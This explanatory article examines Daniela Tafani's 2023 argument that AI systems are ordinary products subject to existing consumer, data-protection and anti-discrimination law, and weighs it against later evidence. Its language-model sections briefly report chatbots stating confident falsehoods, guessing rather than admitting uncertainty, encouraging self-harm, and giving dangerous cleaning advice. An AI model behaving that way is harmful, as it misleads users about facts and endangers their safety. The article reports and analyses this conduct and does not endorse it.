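# Daniela Tafani's "Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?": the argument that AI is already subject to ordinary law

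## The essay and the events of spring 2023

Daniela Tafani is a political philosopher in the Department of Political Science at the University of Pisa. In May 2023 the *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, an online journal of political philosophy on the university's site, published her essay "Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?" (pages 1–13), subtitled "La cosiddetta «intelligenza artificiale» e il risveglio del diritto". The full title translates as "Systems out of control or outlaw products? So-called 'artificial intelligence' and the awakening of law". *Fuorilegge*, the everyday Italian word for an outlaw, is also an adjective meaning "illegal".

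Tafani answers the question in her title by arguing that AI systems are products, and that laws already in force apply to the companies that sell them, as they do to any seller of a dangerous or useless product. She argues that large technology companies have used the name "artificial intelligence" to sell systems for jobs that those systems cannot do, or that nothing could do. Many people believe that AI is too new for existing law to cover, a belief that Tafani calls the myth of the legal vacuum and thinks benefits the sellers.

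This account of the essay follows two later works in which Tafani cites it, the slides *Etica* (September 2023) and the article *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (July 2024). In the slides, she cites the essay for the myth of the legal vacuum and for a list of products that do not do what their makers advertise: self-driving cars, natural language generators, and predictive optimisation, which means making decisions about individuals based on a machine's forecast of their behaviour.

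The article draws on the essay for four general points. First, companies have made certain stories about AI part of common sense, and these stories set the terms of every public discussion. Second, one of these stories holds that technology is unstoppable and "here to stay", which rules out asking whether a particular system should exist. Third, the usual remedy for a product that is dangerous and does not work is to ban its distribution, and Tafani sees no reason to try to teach morals to a calculating system instead. Fourth, AI is subject to ordinary legislation like any other product or service.

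### The two halves of the title

The phrase "out of control" was current in spring 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" among the laboratories to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control.

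Meanwhile, some authorities were treating the same technology as a commercial service that might be breaking the law. The Italian data protection authority took its first measure on ChatGPT on 30 March (Orlando 2023). In April, the US Federal Trade Commission and three other federal agencies declared that they would also enforce existing law against automated systems.

The first half of Tafani's title reads like a reply to the letter. The wording and date support that reading, but it remains an inference because neither the slides nor the 2024 article mentions the letter. The closest either comes to commenting on it is a passage in the article about billionaires who invite the public to worry about the future of humanity instead of the present. In the slides, Tafani also asks whether the issue with GPT-4 is "future risks or real harms", above a list of dangers taken from OpenAI's own technical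 report. OpenAI's report covers both. Invented facts and personal data in the training material were already defects in 2023, while weapons proliferation and the possible emergence of risky behaviour are close to what worried the letter's signatories.

Describing an AI system as out of control makes the danger seem to come from the system itself and makes its developers look like the experts best placed to control it, whereas calling it a product implies that somebody designed it, sold it and can be made to pay for the damage. Tafani argues that companies deliberately encourage the first description, because presenting immature technology as intelligent and autonomous lets them sell what should have stayed in the laboratory and avoid answering for the results. She therefore sees the political problem as the misalignment between the interests of the technology monopolies and the public interest,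 rather than between an artificial mind and human values.

Enrico Nardelli (2023) looked at AI in a similar way. In *China to require 'security assessment' for new AI products*, posted to an Italian mailing list on 16 April 2023, he complained that the Chinese plan had drawn no reaction there. He wrote that any other product put into public use has to meet safety requirements, and he considered this so fundamental that every other reflection on AI should come second.

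Taken literally, though, the two halves of the title are compatible. A car whose brakes fail at random is both out of control and illegal to sell. Tafani had used the phrase "fuori controllo" (out of control) shortly before, in *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* (Tafani, 2023), whose title compares ethics to a lark mirror, a hunter's decoy. That article discusses the practice of placing a human supervisor over an automated system. She argued that no person can do this job, which requires stepping in with lightning speed or correcting a verdict whose grounds nobody can inspect. In her account, the supervisor is there to take the blame, and the arrangement lends legitimacy to systems that in fact remain "fuori controllo". She therefore treats lack of control as a further defect in the product, and does not claim that the makers have their systems under control.

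The open letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, which is itself a legal demand. Tafani disagrees with the letter more sharply over new rules, as it also called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI. In the slides, citing the essay, Tafani argues that demanding laws written specially for each technology starts a race that legislators always lose, and that companies sell outside the law while the race lasts.

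### What "so-called artificial intelligence" refers to

The subtitle puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks and calls it "so-called". Tafani explains why in the slides, using a distinction from the computer scientists Peter Lewis, Stephen Marsh and Jeremy Pitt. The term can name a range of technologies, but it can also be a speech act, something people do by saying it. In this second sense, it is a story, drawn largely from science fiction, that makes a product seem extraordinary and helps its owner exercise control or make a profit without taking responsibility. Tafani's example is a call centre that tells its remote workers that an "AI system" is watching them. Two years after the essay, in *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Tafani (2025) still wrote of "so-called" artificial intelligence, which she now described as a by-product of a business model based on surveillance.

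Most of these products are based on machine learning, which means building a statistical model from examples instead of writing explicit rules. Tafani (2024), in *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di IA*, contrasts it with the older, symbolic kind of AI, which descends from logic. A symbolic system reaches its answer by applying rules of deduction, and the same rules explain the answer. Machine learning shifts the work from instructing the computer to supplying it with data. Suppose a company wants software to tell whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody can write down the rules for this, because nobody can list everything that matters in a face. The company instead collects many pairs of photographs for which it knows the right answer. The model starts as a set of arbitrary numbers and produces an answer for each pair. A procedure measures how far these answers are from the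 right ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times. The resulting model usually gets such pairs right, but it contains no rule that anyone could read and check.

Tafani accepts that this brought real and rapid progress in some tasks, including recognising faces, searching by image, identifying music and generating text. Following the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, she attributes the speed of that progress to three shortcuts. Developers relied on correlations where they had no account of causes. They took data in bulk, as they found it, rather than paying to select it carefully. And when the variable that mattered was expensive to measure, they used a cheaper proxy, often the small choices that millions of users make online. In her view, the resulting systems are opaque and fragile. Irrelevant details can sway them, and their mistakes can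 be absurd. In her 2024 article, she concludes that such "automated statistics" have no intelligence as such and belong only in tasks with a high tolerance for risk.

The description of how developers make these models is standard, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. Knowing how a model was trained does not by itself establish what it can do, which requires testing particular products at particular tasks.

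### Ethics washing and cultural capture

To explain why anyone would discuss a faulty product as a moral problem, Tafani uses two terms that were already common among critics of the industry.

Ethics washing is the use of talk about ethics to avoid or delay legal regulation. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes technology firms that publish ethics guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. In the September 2023 slides, Tafani makes the same charge by describing a washing machine that floods the house at every wash. The repair technician insists that it works perfectly and that the only open question is how to program it for "fairness" to achieve "value alignment". Tafani suggests that no customer would put up with this, yet companies have answered complaints about automated decisions in much the same way.

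Institutions and companies have issued hundreds of sets of ethical principles for AI, and Tafani cites studies that found they had no practical effect. She also cites Stanford's *AI Index* for 2022, which found that research on AI ethics had grown explosively since 2014, while AI systems had become more prone to reproduce the discrimination in their data as they grew more powerful. She presents the case of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, as typical. By her account, Google dismissed them because they refused to take their names off a paper about the environmental and social harms of large language models or to soften its conclusions. Google has described Gebru's departure as a resignation.

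Some critics went on to reject ethics altogether. Van Maanen reports warnings against doing so, and Tafani, herself a philosopher, doesn't do so either. She notes that critics exposed corporate "ethics" so effectively that many people came to dismiss all moral philosophy as useless or harmful, a reaction known as ethics bashing. The quotation marks around «etica» in her title distinguish moral philosophy from the discourse she criticizes, which companies pay for because it improves their reputation.

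Cultural capture is a wider notion. Economists and political scientists speak of regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests, through lobbying or other inducements. Capture is cultural when the industry has brought regulators and the public to share its assumptions, so that it hardly needs to apply pressure. Tafani writes that officials then consult the industry's lobbyists as experts, because they already agree with them about what regulation is for, and anyone who starts from other premises seems backward or a Luddite. She compares company funding of AI ethics to tobacco companies funding and directing research on how to reduce the effects of smoking. She says the AI industry's influence extends to the framing of research, its results and even its tone. For tone, she cites a Reuters report of December 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike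 a positive tone".

This is good evidence of motive and pressure, but it does not show that any particular finding in AI ethics is false. Some of the critics Tafani cites on corporate influence also presented their work at FAccT, a major conference in the field she describes as company-funded down to the refreshments. She answers that companies absorb criticism by co-opting the weaker critics, and punish the rest. But if published criticism counts as absorbed and criticism that disappears counts as punished, it is hard to say what would count against her thesis.

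### From ethics to law

The May essay continues work that began with the critique of ethics and moved towards law within about eight months. In October 2022, Tafani argued in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022) that these narratives present the harm done by automated decisions as a matter for technical adjustment, when the real issue is monopoly power, which calls for legal tools. She predicts at the end of the abstract that once people see through the narratives, it will be clear that "legal intervention is required", and that getting it will probably take social conflict. On 14 October, Tafani (2022) offered the paper for open peer review on the journal's site.

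The following month, Tafani's *Automaticamente illegali* (2022) presented a proposal by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri that the law should treat AI systems as illegal until the company behind them proves otherwise. The company would have to show, among other things, that its technology is accurate and does not discriminate or manipulate.

The lark-mirror article of April 2023 joins the two strands. Most of it is about ethics as a decoy, but the third section closes by comparing the law to the stone guest who comes to dinner in the Don Juan legend. The law arrives as the story about AI ethics, which was meant to keep it away, dissolves. Tafani observes that calls for drastic legal intervention were now coming from several quarters. The fourth and last section returns to Pasquale and Malgieri's presumption of illegality. The article also quotes warnings that the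 Federal Trade Commission published that February and March against companies exaggerating what their AI can do.

By the time of Tafani's May essay, critics were still calling for the law to be applied, but authorities in Italy and the United States had also begun to act. Tafani calls this an awakening (*risveglio*) in her subtitle. The word suits her thesis because it implies that the law already existed and that its enforcers had been slow to use it.

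## Why Tafani treats AI systems as defective products

Tafani does not set out her case in numbered steps, but her writings from 2022 to 2024 rely on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Companies sell machine learning for tasks that it cannot do, or that nothing can do.
2. A machine-learning system is an artefact. People made it, and people decided what to sell it for.
3. When an artefact is dangerous or does not work, the sensible response is to take it off the market. Nobody tries to teach it morals.
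4. The sensible response to these systems is therefore to take them off the market and make their sellers answer for the damage.

Tafani compares AI systems to a washing machine that floods the house while a technician talks about fairness, to make withdrawing them from sale seem obvious. In *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale* (2023), she writes that machine-learning systems are no more intelligent than an old washing machine and, like it, are products of human work. She first made the comparison in 2022 with a dishwasher, writing that asking which pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice is like devising an ethics for a broken dishwasher so that it can decide fairly whose room to flood. In the same essay, she calls an automatic soap dispenser that doesn't work for black people simply a machine that doesn't work, and says it should be taken off the market.

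Few people would dispute that AI systems are artefacts. Tschider, in the law review article *Humans Outside the Loop*, describes people exerting control at every stage, from selecting the data to testing and tuning the product. But an artefact can still raise unusual legal problems. *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, a paper in legal theory, grants that current AI may be no more intelligent than a fridge or a toaster, but argues that some of it has challenged basic pillars of the law. Its example is whether anyone should ever fully automate lethal force.

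Tafani relies mainly on the claim that the products do not work. She thinks companies exploit a natural mistake. If a program translates a sentence, people readily believe it understands the sentence, and if it can identify a face, they may believe it can pick out a thief. She borrows two names for such errors. The "fallacy of AI functionality" is the assumption that a system can do whatever task somebody has given it. The "fallacy of the first step", a phrase from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is the assumption that early success is part of a continuous path to the final goal, as though the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

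In the lark-mirror article, Tafani also makes the stronger claim that the failures are not occasional and that no technical fix can prevent them, because this is how machine learning ordinarily works when people use it for the wrong tasks. If she is right, the products she names should not have improved much since 2023.

### Self-driving cars

Tafani's main example is Tesla, which sold an option named "Full Self-Driving Capability" for thousands of dollars although the car still needed an attentive driver. She cites a January 2023 Reuters report on a Tesla engineer's testimony that the company had staged a promotional video. She also cites Tesla's defence in court that failing to reach a long-term goal is not fraud.

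Tafani extended her claim well beyond Tesla, writing that "self-driving" cars did not drive themselves with current technology. In 2022, she had listed driving on ordinary city streets among the tasks that require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of what people can do. As evidence, she cited tests in which cars hit every oncoming vehicle that entered their lane and a third of the cyclists who crossed it. Those figures match tests that the American Automobile Association published in May 2022. The tested cars had driver assistance, which leaves a human in charge. By then Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been carrying passengers around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel for more than a year.

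Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crashes of its driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles in four American cities with human crash rates in the same areas. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures come from the company, which also chooses where its cars run, and remote staff can advise the cars in unclear situations. The mileage is also too low to show much about deaths alone, since there is only about one death per 80 million miles on American roads. Even so, driverless cars now do a job that Tafani thought impossible without AGI, and on this evidence they injure fewer people than human drivers do.

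Her complaint about Tesla's marketing has held up better. In 2024, Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software. The product framework is still needed even where self-driving cars have succeeded. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, just as a car maker would recall cars with faulty brakes.

### Predictive optimisation

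Tafani most often attacks systems that companies sell to predict what a particular person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, an applicant will work well, a student will drop out or a borrower will repay. She compares them to astrology, which also combines mathematics with the superstition that every connection means something. One of her examples is a patient who cannot get opioids because a vet prescribed similar drugs for the patient's dogs under the patient's name. She adds that acting on such forecasts helps to make them true. If skin colour predicts who the police will stop, and the police act on the prediction, they will stop more of the same people.

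She takes much of this from Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2022), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages to find real examples of predictive optimisation, and then chose eight with serious consequences for the people concerned. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. They tested the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency against seven objections:

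- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because knowing who is at risk does not reveal what would help.
- The outcome in the data is often not the one that matters. Courts care about crimes, for example, but the records show arrests.
- The people in the training data may differ from those whom the system later judges.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Changing the algorithm does not cure unequal performance across groups.
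- People have little chance to contest the result.
- People who know how a system scores them may change their behaviour to suit it.

They found that the objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily resolve them. Their work is a review and a conceptual argument, not a new test of the systems' accuracy. They conclude that developers should have to prove their systems harmless. In *Do AI systems have politics?*, Tafani goes further and says that the only rational policy is to ban the use and sale of such systems wherever they significantly affect people's lives.

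The best evidence that social outcomes are hard to predict comes from Salganik and colleagues' *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for when the child was fifteen. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

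More recent studies complicate the comparison with astrology. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and colleagues (2025) examined nearly ten years of data from a system that warns Wisconsin schools which pupils may drop out. Unlike astrology, the system accurately ranked pupils by risk. But the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using information about pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

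Medicine offers a stronger case for prediction. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the medical histories of about 400,000 British people to forecast more than a thousand diseases. Given one person who later developed a disease and one who did not, the model assigned the first a higher risk about three times in four on average, and about two times in three with Danish records. Its forecasts could help a health service plan screening, but they are far from certain for a given patient.

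Tafani is therefore wrong if she means that these systems have no predictive power. Her criticism is stronger against anyone who sells a risk score as knowledge of what one person will do, or who assumes that an accurate score will improve the decision. It has held up better for this kind of product than for the other two she discusses.

### Language generators

Tafani describes a language model as a program that uses statistics about the distribution of words to produce more words. Its makers programmed it to produce sequences that resemble its training text or the answers its human trainers wrote, not to give correct answers. Companies nevertheless present it as something that knows, advises and judges. She regards a text-completion program that writes "I" and "I'm sorry" as deceptive by design. She prefers to call its errors "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather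 than "hallucinations", the industry's term. In Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

In 2022, Tafani wrote that such a program understands its text no more than an old typewriter does. To explain why people believe otherwise, she described a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

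Tafani's description of the training is now out of date. Developers still start with the statistics of text, but many then reward a model for correct answers. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave its R1 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced whatever led to correct answers.

Tafani's claim that the output has no informational value has fared worse. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026), reports that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities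 certified it as correct after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore contributed more than a typewriter, which adds nothing to what the typist puts in. One can still deny that Claude understands mathematics, but that question belongs to the philosophy of mind and has little bearing on whether the product works.

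The proof also has limited relevance to ordinary use, because few questions come with a program that can check the answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with sources. Models have since improved, so the figure may well be lower today. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which makes guessing the better strategy. A model that guesses in this way is somewhat like Frankfurt's bullshitter, but the diagnosis also suggests a remedy, changing the tests, whereas Tafani had said that no technical fix was possible.

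In slides from May 2025, Tafani still classed every AI system in use as "narrow", meaning able to do only one or a few specific tasks. Even then, this was a poor description of chatbots that could translate, write software and solve mathematics problems. A buyer today needs to know which of a model's many uses are reliable.

### How blame moves from the maker to the user

Tafani argues that many of these products would not be worth selling if their makers had to pay for the harm the products ordinarily cause. Companies therefore gain when people regard a product as an agent.

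One way to shift blame is to appeal to the "responsibility gap", an idea from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. A system that learns may act in ways its maker could not foresee, so it seems unfair to blame the maker, and there may be nobody else to blame. Tafani replies that the gap appears only if one tacitly treats the system as a person. She argues that if it is a set of techniques for processing data, responsibility can be settled by the old rule that whoever takes the profit also bears the loss.

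Another way is to pass the blame to the customer. Tafani points to OpenAI's terms of use, which in 2023 made users responsible for the system's answers as well as for what they typed, although they had no control over the answers. She compares this to Acchiappacitrulli, the town in *Pinocchio* where a judge jails the puppet for having been robbed. OpenAI was also offering its models to the public as experiments while selling paid versions. In her view, blurring research and commerce let the company distribute an unsafe product and have the public test it for free.

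Her most serious example is again Tesla. She writes that the company apparently designed its Autopilot to switch off a second before impact, so that the records would show a human in charge. American safety investigators found crashes in which Autopilot had switched off less than a second before impact, but they did not find that Tesla had designed it to do so to shift the blame. Tesla says its own statistics include any crash within five seconds of Autopilot switching off. A system that switches off when it can no longer handle the situation would leave the same records. The design may still be dangerous, since nobody can take over a car in under a second, but intent remains unproven.

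### "AI ethics", alignment and ethics bashing

Tafani argues that AI ethics, which companies now call "value alignment", helps sellers because it treats a defective product as a pupil in need of better values. She says a machine could make moral judgements only if people first agreed on a moral theory that resolves every apparent dilemma and expressed it in computable form. The machine would also need to understand language, tell causes from correlations and have common sense. All this would take AGI, which does not exist, so she concludes that fairness and alignment can only be ethics washing.

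Tafani has a simpler argument against trying to make predictive systems fair. If a system does not predict anything, removing its bias leaves at most an unbiased system that does not work. Something close to this happened in Amsterdam, as Guo, Geiger and Braun reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city built a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation and corrected it when it proved biased against people without Dutch nationality. In a live trial, the corrected model was biased against other groups instead and did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

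The legal scholar Elettra Bietti objects to dismissing ethics along with its corporate uses. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Bietti argues that critics make the same mistake as the companies when they equate moral philosophy with ethics boards and public relations. Moral philosophy is inquiry into what people should do, and it can be used to question self-regulation as readily as to defend it.

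Tafani cites Bietti and recognises the danger. In 2022, she complained that industry money was creating distrust of ethics, and called for an "authentic" AI ethics that would deal with pay, environmental costs and monopoly power. She also makes a moral objection to sorting people by statistics, which she says treats them as things. Bietti's criticism therefore does not apply to her view of philosophy as a whole. It does apply when she lists value alignment, algorithmic fairness and AI safety as interchangeable names for the same distraction, because a company's motive for funding research does not determine whether the research is good.

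Her argument also overlooks a more modest kind of alignment. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, one of the dangers she quotes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Engineers can retrain it to respond differently without settling moral theory or giving it a conscience. In her terms, they are repairing the washing machine. In 2022 she wrote that AI systems could not reject even choices that everyone finds repugnant, and gave the example of Delphi, a research prototype that approved of genocide if it made someone happy. Today's commercial chatbots routinely reject such proposals, whether or not any moral judgement is involved. She could fairly reply that repairing a product does not release the seller from liability for the damage it caused.

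### Whether the law needs the products to be broken

Most of the case for applying existing law doesn't depend on AI products working badly, so improvements since 2023 haven't weakened that part of it. A shop that tracked its customers with a perfectly accurate face-recognition system could still break data protection law, and a company could infringe copyright while training an excellent language model. Tafani's list of what is wrong with ChatGPT includes unreliable answers, but also surveillance and "automated plagiarism", which are not malfunctions.

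Tafani makes a similar argument about predictive optimisation in her 2024 paper. Under such systems, she writes, people cannot know in advance which rules will apply to them, everyone is kept under surveillance as a suspect, and people's rights depend on their economic or emotional circumstances. Better predictions would not resolve any of these objections, and they might encourage governments to use the systems more.

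The claim that a product does not work matters more for the remedy. A regulator who accuses a seller of false advertising has to show that the product does not do what the seller promised, and that case is far easier to make against Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" than against a Waymo taxi. Withdrawing a product as useless or dangerous likewise requires evidence about that product in that use. Tafani's three categories are too broad to provide such evidence, since each now includes systems that do at least part of their job well.

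People harmed by a clearly unsafe product may still have no effective legal claim. Tschider agrees with Tafani that people control every step of making AI, but finds very few legal options when a company makes an unsafe product.

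## Why Tafani says existing law already applies

Most laws do not mention the techniques that companies use. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race breaks the law whether he relies on his own prejudice or on a program that reproduces it from old hiring records. Tafani argues from this generality that the legal vacuum is a myth, since no statute exempts AI. In her 2022 article on the presumption of illegality, she adds a point from the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, that the law recognises only persons and things. Every AI system that exists, or that anyone can reasonably foresee, is a thing that people have made, and therefore a product.

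### Legal vacuum and legal vagueness

Tafani concedes that it can be hard to apply an old rule to a new product. She argues that a legal answer exists in such cases, but people may doubt what it means, especially where there are no precedents. She calls this legal vagueness (*vaghezza giuridica*). A judge has to decide how a vague rule applies, and later judges can follow that decision. If there were a true legal vacuum, the judge would instead have to dismiss the claim of anyone harmed by an AI product.

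While legislators write a new law for each new technology, companies profit from the delay by selling as though no law applied. In her 2024 article, Tafani writes that venture capitalists can earn a return on a technology that doesn't work, as long as people believe in it for long enough and someone other than the company bears the cost of any damage.

Tafani's side of the argument had an example in the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. Giuseppe "Beppe" Attardi (2023), writing on Nexa, the mailing list of a research centre in Turin, complained that legislators had hurriedly added rules on generative AI, which the draft had not covered a few months earlier. He preferred the approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people general rights and leaves authorities and courts to punish violations, so nobody has to list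 every forbidden case in advance.

But the GDPR was a new law. It replaced a 1995 directive, partly because technology had changed, so legislators can keep up if they write in general terms. Courts are slow too. A vague rule becomes clear only after somebody sues, and few people will pay to bring a test case over a modest loss. A company can profit from an unsettled rule for years, much as it would if there were no rule.

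The absence of an exemption also doesn't prove Tafani's claim that existing law already applies to AI. For example, a law about movable goods may not cover software, even if it contains no exemption for software, because software is not a movable good. Whether existing law covers an AI product depends on the wording of each rule.

### The legal bubble

Tafani borrows the term "legal bubble" from the scholar Marco Giraudo to argue that companies do more than take advantage of slow legislators. In her summary, the large technology companies built their business on taking and selling personal data in violation of protected rights. They were betting on a later "legal bailout", in which governments would give up those rights because they believed nobody could stop the technology. As in a financial bubble, the value depends on a shared expectation. Investors pay for data and models as though the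 company were entitled to them, and every new customer makes it more awkward for an authority to intervene. If the authorities enforce the law anyway, much of that value may disappear.

The term suits a company that knows it is breaking the law. It is less convincing where the law is vague, since a company may believe that its use of data is lawful and may be right. Tafani says both that companies systematically violate the law and that the law is often unclear. When a practice is disputed, a court may have to decide whether the company broke the law or took advantage of uncertainty about what the law requires.

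She sees a related tactic in OpenAI's release of "experimental" models to paying users, under terms that made those users responsible for the output. If the 1985 European directive on product liability covered chatbots at all, calling a product experimental gave its seller little protection. The directive excused makers who had not distributed a product commercially, but a company that sold subscriptions could hardly use that defence. The directive also barred makers from using a contract to escape liability to the people they injured.

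### The joint statement of April 2023

Tafani's main example of the awakening of law is the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, which four US officials issued on 25 April 2023. They were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They pledged to monitor how companies develop and use automated systems, and to protect people's rights, as the CFPB put it, "regardless of whether legal violations occur through traditional means or advanced technologies".

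Chopra and colleagues claimed no new powers. Each agency relied on laws that it already enforced:

- The CFPB enforces consumer finance law, under which a lender who refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. It had announced in 2022 that a lender could not excuse itself by pleading that its model was too complex to explain.
- The Civil Rights Division enforces the constitutional and statutory bans on discrimination. It had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants.
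- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against discrimination at work. It had published guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software.
- The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It had warned companies not to make claims about AI that they could not support, and had made some firms destroy algorithms that they had trained on data they should not have collected.

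Destroying an algorithm is roughly what would happen if Giraudo's bubble burst, because the company loses what it built as well as the data it took.

Tafani closed a lecture in July 2023 with Khan's summary of the position: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In the FTC announcement, Khan added that companies must not use claims of innovation as cover for breaking the law.

The joint statement is good evidence that senior enforcers rejected the idea of a legal vacuum, at least for American federal law. It does not settle how courts would read any particular statute, and the signatories' successors were free to choose other priorities. Tafani also reports that the FTC had decided to treat the general failure of whole categories of AI products as misleading advertising or fraud. The FTC would still have to prove its case against each seller, and the joint statement was mainly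 about discrimination.

*The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023) reported in July that the agency was asking whether OpenAI had harmed people's reputations through false statements. Adam Kovacevich, the head of an industry coalition, accepted that the FTC could police data security and misleading claims, but doubted that it had authority over defamation or the content of ChatGPT's answers.

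### A chatbot under the law of 2023

A hypothetical case, not taken from Tafani, shows how far the rules reached in Europe. In mid-2023, an Italian consumer subscribes to a chatbot that a company advertises as a source of reliable answers. He asks about a local dentist and gets the false reply that a court convicted her of fraud. He then asks how to clean a stained bath and gets advice to mix bleach with an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages his lungs.

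Both events have real counterparts. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 over a ChatGPT answer that falsely claimed he had been accused of embezzlement. Tafani's slides link to a report about a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot, which generated a recipe that would produce chlorine gas.

The dentist's best route is data protection law. Under the GDPR, any information about an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is false. Whoever decides why and how to process such data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is inaccurate. The dentist can demand a correction, complain to the data protection authority and sue for any damage.

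It is less clear what the company then has to do. It would have to block certain answers or retrain the model, because a language model does not contain a file on the dentist that an engineer could edit. The standard of accuracy also depends on the purpose of the processing. The company might argue that its purpose is to generate plausible text, although its own advertising would weaken that argument.

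The company also needs a lawful basis for using personal data in training. It could not realistically ask for consent from everyone who appears on the web, so its most likely alternative is "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. In mid-2023, no court had settled whether training a language model passed that test.

Members of Nexa disagreed about whether the company should be held responsible for such a sentence. In the discussion of Zakrzewski's article, Fabio Alemagna compared ChatGPT to a generator of random sentences and argued that a user who types in a real person's name and then publishes a defamatory result is to blame. Giacomo Tesio replied that the company chose to build the software and publish its output, and that criminal law would be worthless if people could escape it by automating the offence.

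They were partly talking about different acts. A user who spreads the accusation may be liable, but the company still has its own duties over the data. Alemagna's point does have some force in defamation law, where liability often depends on what the defendant knew or intended, because nobody at the company knew that the sentence existed.

Carlo Blengino, a lawyer, raised a broader objection in an exchange with Tafani (2023). He wrote that Europeans had begun to use the GDPR as a club for purposes unrelated to data protection, such as regulating markets, suppressing unwelcome content and pursuing defamation where none had occurred. He feared that a flexible law built on balancing competing interests would lose its meaning and become incompatible with innovation. Tafani replied that innovation can take many directions and that somebody chooses among them. In her view, protected rights conflict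 only with the business model of the companies that currently choose.

Her reply answers the worry about innovation but not Blengino's main point. The dentist's real complaint is about her reputation, and a law about data is an indirect way to deal with it.

Blengino also warned against assuming that American and European authorities were enforcing the same rules. Maurizio Borghi, a co-director of the Nexa centre, had taken the FTC's questions as a sign that it considered it illegal to train AI on personal data without consent. Blengino answered that "personal information" in American law mostly means details that directly identify someone, such as a name and address, which is a much narrower category than "personal data" under the GDPR. Existing law therefore differs between the US and Europe, even if AI is not exempt in either.

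Consumer law covers the company's advertising. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to mislead the average consumer about what a product can do, if this is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy it. A company that promises reliable answers while knowing that its chatbot makes them up clearly risks breaching the directive. But the directive only covers conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, so it is doubtful whether a single answer about a dentist or a bath counts. The dentist, who bought nothing, is also not protected as a consumer.

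The company would probably point to a notice warning that answers may be wrong. Guido Vetere (2024) asked on Nexa why a suitable disclaimer should not be enough. In response, Tafani cited a speech in which an FTC commissioner explained that the agency judges a statement by how a reasonable person would understand it, regardless of what a trained expert knows about the technology. Vetere replied that this rules out only deceptive disclaimers. He was right about the principle, but in practice a small warning beneath a confidently worded answer may do little to correct the impression that the advertising created.

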